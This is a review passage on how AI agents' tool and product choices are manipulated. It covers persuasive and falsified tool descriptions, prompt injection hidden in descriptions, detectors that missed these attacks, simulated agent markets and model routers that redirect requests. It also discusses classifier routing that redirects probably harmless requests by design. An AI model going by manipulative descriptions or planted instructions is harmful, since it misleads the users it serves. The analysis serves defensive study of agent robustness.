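In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much an ordinary seller could gain by rewriting a tool's name and description without changing what the tool does. They assumed the seller could see rivals' descriptions, a sample of requests and its own usage figures, as it might on a commercial platform. They tested six models, again with five tools per task. On average, a tool's share of selections rose from about 20 percent to 81.6 percent with DeepSeek, 73.6 percent with OpenAI's GPT-OSS and about 50 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 3 Mini. It rose least with Llama 3.1, to 34 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result from up to ten rewrites. A seller who could see neither the requests nor the rivals' descriptions still reached about 60 percent, compared with about 80 percent for one who could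 see both.

Sneh and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, adding the same promotional text, including invented endorsements, to each tool's description. It beat the tailored text on five of the six models, and Grok 3 Mini chose the tool with this text 89.5 percent of the time. A model that sees only the description has no way to check whether an endorsement is real.

Sellers can also lie about competitors. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that used tools through the Model Context Protocol. In four tests, agents chose a tool that falsely described its rival as obsolete 80 to 100 percent of the time, and one that merely claimed to be the best 50 to 90 percent of the time. The paper reports success rates above 80 and above 70 percent, which is true of the averages (87.5 and 72.5 percent) but not of every test. Each test had only ten trials, so an observed 80 percent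 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The paper also doesn't name the model or report how often the model would have chosen the same tool with an honest description.

A tool's description can be false by omission. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), the malicious tool performs the advertised task but could also do something harmful that the agent never sees. The attacker has no access to the victim's system and prepares the description on a different model. Dai and colleagues prepared descriptions on Llama 3.3 and tested them on four other models, with ten tools in each list. These models chose the malicious tool 74 to 92 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was the most susceptible.

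Those rates look higher than ToolTweak's, but the malicious tool usually had only one real competitor on the list, so an even split would have given it about 50 percent. In a harder test with three suitable honest tools, where an even split would have given it 25 percent, Llama 3.3 chose the malicious tool 75.9 percent of the time. Adding more malicious tools helped the attacker, who won 95 percent of the time with three of them against one honest tool.

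Dai and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank tool descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). Their attack descriptions averaged 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but it suggests that asking users to read and approve descriptions would stop few such attacks.

### Hidden instructions

A tool description can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. This differs from persuasive text, which only describes the tool. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's tool description as one stream of text.

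ToolHijacker is an attack that adds a malicious tool to a library to get an agent to choose it. The attacker knows the task but can't see the other tools, the retriever or the model. Shi and colleagues added a single malicious tool to a library of either 199 or 9,650 benign ones. They tested eight models on seven tasks per library, each phrased in 100 ways. Without the attack, the models chose a suitable tool 87 to 100 percent of the time. With it, they chose the malicious tool 70 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, the library and the version of the attack.

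The attack was somewhat less effective in the larger library, where one version succeeded against GPT-4o 85 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent in the small one. The retriever returned the malicious tool for 95 percent of requests in the large library, so GPT-4o must have selected it in about 89 percent of those cases. Older, handwritten injections succeeded against GPT-4o at most 32 percent of the time, mainly because they had little to do with the request, so the retriever seldom returned them.

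An instruction in a tool's description can do harm even if the agent never uses that tool, so choosing the right tool doesn't always protect the user. In two tests by Guo and colleagues, one tool's description changed how the agent used another tool in seven of ten trials in one test and eight of ten in the other.

In this comparison of the four attack studies, the 50 percent figure for Dai and colleagues assumes an even split between the malicious tool and one honest competitor.

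| Study | What the attacker can see | Models | Tools the model chooses from | Share without manipulation | Share with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Nothing of the target system | 8 | 5, retrieved from 199 or 9,650 | Not reported | 70–100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Not specified | Not named | Not specified | Not reported | 50–100% |
| Sneh and colleagues | Rival tools, sample requests, usage figures | 6 | 5 | About 20% | 34–82% |
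| Dai and colleagues | Nothing of the target system | 5 | 10 or 20 | About 50% | 73–92% |

### What the defences stopped and what they cost

Paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites every description in neutral terms before the agent sees it, works well against crude boasts. In tests by Sneh and colleagues, it cut the boastful tool's share with Grok 3 Mini from 89 to 23 percent, close to an even split. It worked less well against ToolTweak, whose share fell from 82 to 49 percent with DeepSeek and only from 74 to 63 percent with GPT-OSS. When the seller prepared its text with the defence in mind, these shares rose to 60 and 68 percent. Paraphrasing also requires extra computation for each description and could remove a true claim that one tool is more accurate than another.

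Another option is to choose at random among the suitable tools. Blankenstein and colleagues tried this, using a small model to discard the unsuitable ones first. Of the tools the model kept, 99.6 percent could do the job, but it also discarded 11 percent of the suitable tools, and 23 percent when only two were suitable. Choices became much more even. They did not test the method against an attacker, but in principle it limits how much a seller can gain from a persuasive description, since each of five suitable tools gets only a fifth of the requests. That limit also applies to the best tool, and a seller who lists three copies of the same tool gets three shares.

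Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, performed poorly. They are meant to catch tampering that makes text read oddly, but ToolTweak's descriptions were on average more predictable than the originals. Shi and colleagues tried a version that checks short passages separately. In their large library, it caught at most two of seven malicious tools and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the legitimate ones, or nearly 290 tools. They also tested ToolHijacker on two models trained specifically to ignore instructions inside data. It still succeeded 87 to nearly 100 percent of the time, probably because its text reads like an ordinary description and contains no obvious command.

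Detectors tend to recognise the attacks their designers had in mind. Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on their own attack descriptions, and none caught more than 6.4 percent. One of the five, which uses a language model, caught about 80 percent of ToolHijacker's descriptions. Dai and colleagues rejected a sixth detector because it also flagged every honest description. It looks for text that tells an agent what to do, which normal tool descriptions also contain to some extent.

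The best reported result is for a narrower problem, attacks in which one tool's description affects the use of another. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents Tool-Guard, which checks a planned tool call before the agent makes it. If the call looks suspicious, Tool-Guard separates the tools into groups and has the agent plan again without the suspected influence. This reduced the attacks to a negligible level on two standard tests but required processing about 1.5 times as much text. Tool-Guard isn't designed to stop a malicious tool that an agent chooses for the job the tool advertises.

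### Newer models and larger registries

Newer models don't consistently resist these attacks better. ToolHijacker's simpler version fooled GPT-4o slightly more often than the older GPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often than Claude 3 Haiku. In the ToolTweak experiments, two of the older models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, changed their choices least. More capable models may pay closer attention to descriptions, including whatever a seller puts in them. The Qwen family shows some evidence of progress. In Dai and colleagues' main test, Qwen3.8, from 2026, chose the malicious tool 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 79 percent for Qwen3. GPT-5 is the most capable model in any of the four attack studies, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so it is still unclear whether current frontier models resist better.

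The laboratory experiments gave models lists of five to twenty tools, which is realistic for what a model sees after retrieval. Only Shi and colleagues tested whether a malicious tool could get onto such a list from a library of thousands. Dai and colleagues make the large assumption that the user has already installed the malicious tool. They published a harmless version on a real platform, and an agent in a simulated session chose it every time, but this doesn't show how many people would have installed it.

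Real registries also have information that these experiments leave out, such as tools' prices and reputations, and the stars and downloads that ClawHub uses in its ranking. This could make manipulation harder, though sellers can fake some of these signals too. Long lists lead to wrong choices even without an attacker. In a test by Dai and colleagues, a model's accuracy at finding the right tool fell from 82 percent with 10 tools to 63 percent with 40.

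Most of the experiments have only one manipulative seller, which may be their largest difference from a real market. Many sellers would optimise their text there, and much of the advantage would cancel out. Dai and colleagues tested an honest description against versions from five different attacks, and the version from their own attack won half the time. Sellers would have to keep rewriting their descriptions to hold their share, as websites do for search engines.

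### Replacing descriptions with evidence of performance

Suppose users make a million requests for weather forecasts at one cent each. Five equally good tools that split the requests evenly earn $2,000 each. If one of them raises its share to 81.6 percent, as ToolTweak did with DeepSeek, it earns $8,160 and the others earn $460 each. Preparing a description took Dai and colleagues less than five minutes of computing per task. Making the forecasts more accurate would cost far more and would bring in no extra requests as long as the agent reads only descriptions, so a seller with a limited budget would earn more by spending it on the description.

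Descriptions are a weak guide to quality even when nobody has manipulated them. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,759 real agents from OpenAI's GPT Store and two other marketplaces. It ran about 20 agents on each of 2,952 specific tasks and used a language model to grade the results. The grades agreed with human judgements 97 percent of the time in a sample of 500. The study also tested how well ranking programs could order the agents by performance using only their documentation. On a scale where a perfect order scores 100, random order scored 51 and the best program scored 65. For broadly worded goals, random order scored 48 and the best program again scored 65. In both cases, the best program closed less than a third of the gap between random and perfect order.

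A router could give candidates a short trial before choosing. *AgentSearchBench* reports only small gains from such trials, although its abstract calls the benefit substantial. Trials improved the score for the top five places by less than 2 percent for three of the four ranking programs tested, and lowered it by 2.7 percent for the fourth, which was based on GPT-5.2. Trials helped most when candidates gave clearly different answers, so trial questions that bring out those differences might help more.

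Trials also take time. *AgentHub* (2025) describes a registry that interviews agents to see whether they can do what they advertise. In a test with 24 ambiguous requests, searching the agents' descriptions put the right agent among the top three 95.8 percent of the time and took 0.57 seconds. Adding interviews raised this to 98.6 percent but took 101 seconds. A user waiting for a weather forecast won't accept that delay, though a registry could interview agents in advance and store the results. It would have to repeat the interviews, because a seller can change an agent after it passes, as attackers did with popular skills on skills.sh.

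Consulting records of past work would take fewer resources. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) proposes a registry that lists each agent's accuracy, speed and cost beside its description. These figures help only if someone other than the seller measures them. *AgentPulse* (2026) draws on 18 public signals, including published benchmarks, package distribution and mentions on social media. Sellers can't change these signals as easily as a description, but they can buy attention, as app developers buy installs.

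*AEP* (2026), a proposed system for communication between agents, reduces an agent's trust score when the evidence for it is weak. The score counts in full if recorded evidence supports it and the system has verified the connection to the agent. It counts for half if there is evidence but no verified connection, and for 30 percent if there is only unverified routing information. This makes empty claims less useful, but it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because agents without a record have trouble getting the work they need to build one. A router could set aside a small share of requests for unproven agents, though some users would get worse results.

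## Simulated markets run by AI agents

The experiments on tool choice end when a model picks a tool from a list. An agent that shops for someone must also question sellers, compare their offers and pay, and each step gives the sellers and the market's operator another chance to influence the agent. Researchers have built simulated markets to study these steps together, and simulated shops to study the final choice more closely.

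### A purchase in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which every customer has an assistant and every business has an agent. One version used invented Mexican restaurants, and another used contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

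An assistant first searches for businesses and gets back their names and descriptions. It has to message the businesses to learn about prices or amenities. Their agents answer and send proposals that list items and prices, and the assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it. Only assistants can search and pay, and only businesses can make proposals. The operator runs the search, carries the messages and handles the payments, so it sees far more than a directory like AGNTCY's, which is no longer involved once an agent has found its match.

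Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by what the customer gains from it:

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, and is set at twice the average price of the items. *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested and 0 otherwise.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas, listed at $10.99, in a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If $10.99 is the average price, *V* is $21.98. Suppose three restaurants serve the dish. The first has both amenities and charges $12.50, for a utility of $9.48. The second also has both and charges $9.50, for a utility of $12.48. The third charges only $8.50 but has no outdoor seating, so *F* is 0 and the utility is −$8.50. Compared with choosing the second restaurant, choosing the first lowers the customer's utility by $3, and choosing the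 third lowers it by almost $21. An assistant that picks the lowest price without checking for outdoor seating therefore does worse than one that buys nothing. This scoring is harsh, since a real customer would still get some value from eating the flautas indoors.

### Search results and first offers

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities across the whole market. Under "perfect search", the operator gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request. In this condition, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They also did better than random choice among the businesses that met every requirement, so price must have influenced their choices to some extent.

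Under ordinary search, assistants wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results matched on menu items. Welfare was lower, although the commercial models still did better than a simple rule that ignored amenities and bought from the cheapest business with the right menu. Asking questions was therefore worthwhile, but it couldn't fully make up for poor search results. Some weaker models had trouble with the basic steps. Qwen3-14b, for example, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses for no apparent reason.

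When the search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, while Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them with no benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text a model has to work with and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

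Assistants accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in at least one case. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, which chose about equally among three identical businesses. Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

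If agents behave like this in real markets, a business will gain more by answering quickly than by improving its product. But taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if the later ones are no better, and this result alone doesn't show that assistants would pass up a clearly better deal. A tougher test would make the best offer arrive last. *PriceBench* (2026), a later benchmark for booking agents, makes the related criticism that the Magentic experiments don't isolate which of several suitable offers an agent prefers.

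An operator that carries the messages could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. It could also deliver its own agent's offer slightly before the others, which rivals would find very hard to prove.

### Which models resisted manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also let a business put false claims in its description. It could invent credentials or popularity, or frighten customers away from its rivals. It could also insert text written to look like instructions to the assistant, in either a basic or a stronger version.

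| Model | False credentials, false popularity, scares about rivals | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | Manipulator received more payments | Manipulator often received all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Large effect from false credentials and popularity | Manipulator often received all payments |
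| Qwen3-4B | Large effect from false credentials and popularity | Manipulator often received all payments |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of the false claims, but in some conditions it always accepted the first offer, so a model that ignores false claims can still be easy to influence through the timing of offers. The manipulative texts were also crude, which made the test easy for the models in the top rows. Tool descriptions that researchers had carefully optimised fooled models as strong as GPT-5.

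### Position and badges in a simulated shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied position in more detail. In its simulated shop, ACES, an agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in its cart. The study covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 versions of the page for each. Each version shuffled the products, changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned badges at random, so a badge carried no information about quality.

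They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score *U*. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

An unbiased agent choosing among eight identical products would pick each one 12.5 percent of the time. According to the estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second product in the top row 27 percent of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third product in the top row most often, at 20 percent. A seller that paid for the top left corner would therefore get nearly three times an even share from GPT-4.1 but slightly less than an even share from Claude.

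The estimates can also be used to calculate how much more a seller can charge for a product with a given feature. If the feature adds *b* to the product's score, and the score falls by *s* for each unit increase in the logarithm of the price, the seller can multiply the price by exp(*b*/*s*) and keep the same score as without the feature. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 and *s* is 1.623, so the seller can charge 2.13 times as much.

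| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The shop's operator controls the layout and the badges. With Gemini, an "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's share of choices from 10 to 43 percent, so an operator could favour its own products without changing the ranking. The operator also has an incentive to hide paid placement from agents, because the "Sponsored" label makes them less likely to choose a product and the operator can charge more for a good position without it.

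The position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, the form in which a registry would return its results. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect for Gemini.

Sellers had less influence here than in the tool experiments. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's title using only true features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, and in three-quarters of cases there was no significant change. Sellers in the ToolTweak experiments gained far more, partly because they had up to ten attempts. The shopping agents in Allouah and colleagues' study could also see prices, ratings and reviews, which probably left less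 room for persuasion.

The agents also differed in which products they chose. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release. After the switch, a different Fitbit's share fell by 25 percentage points, and the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. If most customers used the same assistant, an upgrade like this could ruin a business through no fault of its own.

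### Putting a price on a bias

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured price equivalents directly. They showed an agent two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence of sales talk to one of them. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26 percent, until the agent chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the product's share of choices when it costs *g* percent more than the other,

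price equivalent = the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

Each product appeared first in half the trials and included the sentence in half, so neither position nor differences between the products could distort the average.

The method can detect differences in influence that a simple count of choices misses. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-seller with more than 10,000 customers, and it chose headphones with a pointless sentence about a printed serial number 99 percent of the time. It stopped choosing the headphones with the serial number sentence at a premium of 2 percent, but kept choosing the best-seller until the premium reached 12.9 percent, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

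Position has a similar effect. Over 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first option 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased agent. The figure rose to about 65 percent when the added sentence had little influence. To measure the value of the first position, Buecheler and colleagues removed the sentence and used two identical products. At equal prices, every model nearly always chose the first. GPT-4o switched to the second when the first cost 1.0 percent more, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.2 percent, and GPT-4o mini at 14 percent. Two small models, Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, still chose the first when it cost 80 percent more, mainly because they hardly respond to price.

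A premium of 1 percent is hard to reconcile with ACES, where the top row was worth 113 percent to an earlier Claude. The main reason is probably that the products in ACES differed in many ways at once. When ACES tested products that were identical except for price, Claude Sonnet 4 missed a 1 percent discount only 0.5 percent of the time. Together, the two studies suggest that position does little more than break ties when one option is plainly better value, but has much more influence when an agent has to weigh a lower price against a better rating. Competing agents in a registry will rarely be identical, so a router's choices are more like the ACES choices between varied products.

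Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. *Magentic Marketplace* and ACES used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o was already old when Buecheler and colleagues tested it in July 2026. Other recent studies find that position often matters less. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the average across all models was a loss of 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points for hotels in second to fifth place compared with the first, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models had less position bias than the human participants.

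Claims of popularity seem to be a more persistent problem than the order of options. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the order moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. Adding claims of high sales to shopping options cut accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested.

### When a platform and its sellers exploit the same biases

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) studies what happens when a platform, which controls the position of products, and sellers, who control their descriptions, learn to exploit a shopping agent at the same time. Ordinary collusion is between competitors, who may agree to keep prices high. Affonso calls this kind vertical because the platform and its sellers are at different levels of the market, and tacit because they never communicate. The platform learns that selling high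 ranks brings in money, and sellers learn that certain descriptions win sales, without either needing to know that the agent's biases are the reason.

The model has one platform, six sellers with fixed qualities and prices, and one agent that shops for everyone. The platform decides how much sellers' bids count in the ranking compared with quality, which product gets a badge, and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look good. Each seller decides how much to bid and how aggressively to manipulate its description. All of them learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, repeating what has paid off before. The agent never learns, and it is a formula instead of a language model:

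score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias terms

Affonso based the bias terms on ACES and other studies. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score and a badge adds 1.20. The agent then chooses by the same rule as in ACES. The consumer's surplus is the chosen product's quality minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
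| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, consumers lose 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects simply added up. Manipulative descriptions work best near the top of the list, so they mostly help the best products when the platform ranks by quality. If it ranks by bids instead, a poor product can buy a high place and benefit from manipulation too. In a separate test, sellers' behaviour still benefited consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, but cut consumer surplus by 69 percent when bids alone determined it. Affonso tested no values in between, so the point at which the effect becomes harmful could be anywhere in that range.

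Affonso concludes that whoever controls how options appear to the agent is the "natural target for regulatory intervention". Laws against collusion depend on an agreement, which is absent here. Possible remedies include making platforms liable for designs that are easy to exploit, requiring robustness tests for shopping agents, and preventing a single company from running the marketplace, the ranking and the shopping agent at once.

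The conclusion depends heavily on how poorly the simulated agent judges products. The best seller has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has 0.20 and 0.32. Without the bias terms, their scores differ by only 0.054, so the agent would choose the best product just 6 percent more often than the worst. Consumer surplus would then be about 0.14, which is less than consumers get when the platform and sellers are both exploiting them. Surplus reaches 0.303 in the honest market because the platform uses the agent's biases to steer it towards the best product. Any platform would have power over an agent that judges products this poorly. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, 10.6 of the 19.7 points remained.

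The ACES results also support the model less evenly than Affonso suggests. He attributes a 77 to 23 split between the top and bottom halves of the page to all three ACES models, but the published estimates imply a top-half share of 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 74 percent for GPT-4.1, and 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In addition, the platform earns money only from bids and its customers can't leave, so it has no reason to protect its reputation. These assumptions are too pessimistic for a market with good alternatives. They may be only slightly too pessimistic for a dominant platform, since few of the people Allcott and colleagues had paid to use Bing left when its results got worse.

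### Platforms competing for one request

In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a customer's agent sends a request to six platforms, each of which proposes one product and explains why it fits. The agent ranks the best three, and a simulated user buys one or none. To create each request, the researchers took a real Amazon purchase history, hid the last product the customer had rated highly, and wrote a request which that product would satisfy. They then tracked whether the simulated user bought the hidden product. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played all the roles.

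The hidden product was among the candidates about a fifth of the time when the user had to pick a platform first, and nearly nine times in ten when the agent asked every platform. Most of this gain follows from how the researchers set up the market. On average, 1.5 of the six platforms stocked the product, and the researchers made each of those propose it with a probability of at least 80 percent. A user who picks a platform at random therefore finds it at least 20 percent of the time (0.8 × 1.5/6).

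The results on attention are less predictable. Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made the hidden product 8 percentage points more likely to be among the candidates, but users bought it 13 points less often because it had more competition for the three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six made the product appear on it far more often but raised purchases by only about 2 points. As in *Magentic Marketplace*, more options did not lead to better purchases.

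Hong and colleagues also had a third of the platforms exaggerate by praising their products and playing down the drawbacks, without inventing facts. These platforms won 73 to 78 percent of the first places. The researchers then let each agent record whether a platform's earlier claims had matched its user's experience. The exaggerators' share fell to 36 to 41 percent, close to their share of the market, and users bought the hidden product about 6 percentage points more often.

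This is good evidence that memory can work as a defence, but the exaggerators in the simulation never changed their tactics. A real platform could behave honestly until it had a good record and then start to exaggerate. The reviews also came from a language model, whereas real customers often leave none. As with trust scores, newcomers start without a record.

Competition also moves power from the platforms to whoever runs the agent, because the agent chooses which platforms to query and which answers to rely on. The agent in this study works only for its user. A company that offers such an agent for free might take commissions from platforms or sell products itself, and it would then have the same reasons as Affonso's platform to distort the ranking.

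### From simulated markets to real ones

In a simulation, the researchers decide what everyone wants and can do, so they can test whether a mechanism works at all and whether a change such as keeping records weakens it. The size of a simulated effect is much less informative. Affonso's 37 percent would be different if the platform earned a commission on every sale or lost customers who felt cheated, and measuring how much those things matter requires data from a real platform.

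The simulated agents also differ from products that people use. The agents in ACES chose from a single page and could not open a product's details. The main experiments left out reasoning models because they respond slowly. A company that sells a shopping agent can add its own instructions, filter out suspicious sellers and ask the user to confirm before paying. These measures could remove much of the bias, but they could also introduce new biases, such as a preference for the company's partners.

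The largest gap in these simulations is that they leave out how people and businesses respond over time. The businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* never learn that fast replies win, and no customer returns a meal or complains. None of the simulations lets users switch to a different assistant, so they can't show how much power an assistant's provider would have. Real markets also have refunds, chargebacks and lawsuits that discourage fraud, and criminals who keep inventing tricks that researchers didn't think to include.

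An operator could answer some of these questions by shuffling the order in which real assistants see offers, or delaying some offers by a few seconds, and recording what the assistants buy and what their users later return. Expedia released similar data on searches that showed hotels in random order.

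## Model routers that redirect requests for safety or cost

Companies that sell AI assistants already use routers to decide which model answers each request, mostly choosing among models they own. A router may send an easy question to a cheaper model to save money, or a risky one to a model that can do less damage. When the company owns all the models, no outside seller can influence the router with a description, as sellers of tools do. Users see only the answer and may not know which model wrote it.

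### How a classifier redirects a request

A safety router depends on a classifier, a small AI system trained to sort text into categories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules about which biology requests to allow, then trains the classifier on examples prepared from those rules. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from writing ransomware to everyday debugging. The classifier is meant to stop the two most dangerous classes, but it also stops many requests in the third, such as scanning public systems, which Anthropic considers mostly defensive.

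Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check. A "probe" screens all traffic by examining the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. If the probe finds something related to hacking, a separate language model decides whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model then answers the blocked request.

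The company has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the system redirects it. Suppose *p* is the chance that a request is harmful, *h* is the damage if the strong model answers a harmful one, and *w* is the cost of sending a harmless user to a weaker model. If the weaker model can do no damage, redirecting is worthwhile when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*, or

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *h*)

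If letting a harmful request through does 999 times as much damage as the inconvenience of redirecting a harmless one, the company should redirect any request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless, so a cautious router redirects many harmless requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that get blocked a "safety margin".

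Redirection also inconveniences the user less than a refusal does. If a refusal were ten times as inconvenient as a redirection, the threshold in the example would rise to about 1 percent. So a company that can fall back on a second model has reason to intervene in more conversations than one that can only refuse.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models behind a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answers most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, handles harder ones. The router chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models and which answers they prefer, and on how often the answers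 are correct. Once users reach a usage limit, smaller "mini" models handle their remaining questions.

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, sending users to the mini models also lowers OpenAI's costs. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quotes this claim but doubts that SemiAnalysis correctly describes how GPT-5 works. Users with a fixed subscription pay the same whichever model answers, so OpenAI saves money when a cheaper one does. Users can't easily tell whether the router chose the fast model because their question was easy or to save money. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture.

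Many customers disliked the result, and many blamed the router. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance and that users missed older models, which some had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, one of the older models, for paying users.

In September OpenAI also began using routing for safety. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, as part of a plan to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, subscribers noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. A user, lex-au, tested this and found that prompts meant for GPT-5 went to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety (*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, 2025).

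Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the test in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Turley said that routing happened message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. He also said that the router applied to sensitive and emotional topics in general, which The Decoder noticed was a broader scope than the "acute distress" OpenAI had first described.

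Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reports that subscribers objected to OpenAI overriding their choice of model without telling them. dev.ua adds that they could not turn the routing off. There is a case for compulsory routing, since someone in a crisis may be the least likely to choose a more cautious model. The case for leaving out a notice is much weaker. A notice might feel like a rejection to someone in distress, but without one, users who get a worse answer don't know to ask why.

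OpenAI later listed this rerouting among its improvements for sensitive conversations. When it launched GPT-5, it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. That would end complaints about being sent to the wrong model, but it would make it even harder for outsiders to detect when OpenAI was saving on computation.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic used redirection to release a model that it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone without safeguards. Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. At launch, Anthropic redirected Fable requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, when classifiers linked them to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this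 happened, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

Fable's users therefore get no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 can give, as long as the classifiers work. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, released in September, the classifiers intervened throughout the cybersecurity tasks, so the model did almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. Without those safeguards, Fable 5.1 wrote a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in Firefox. Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8, did so in 131.

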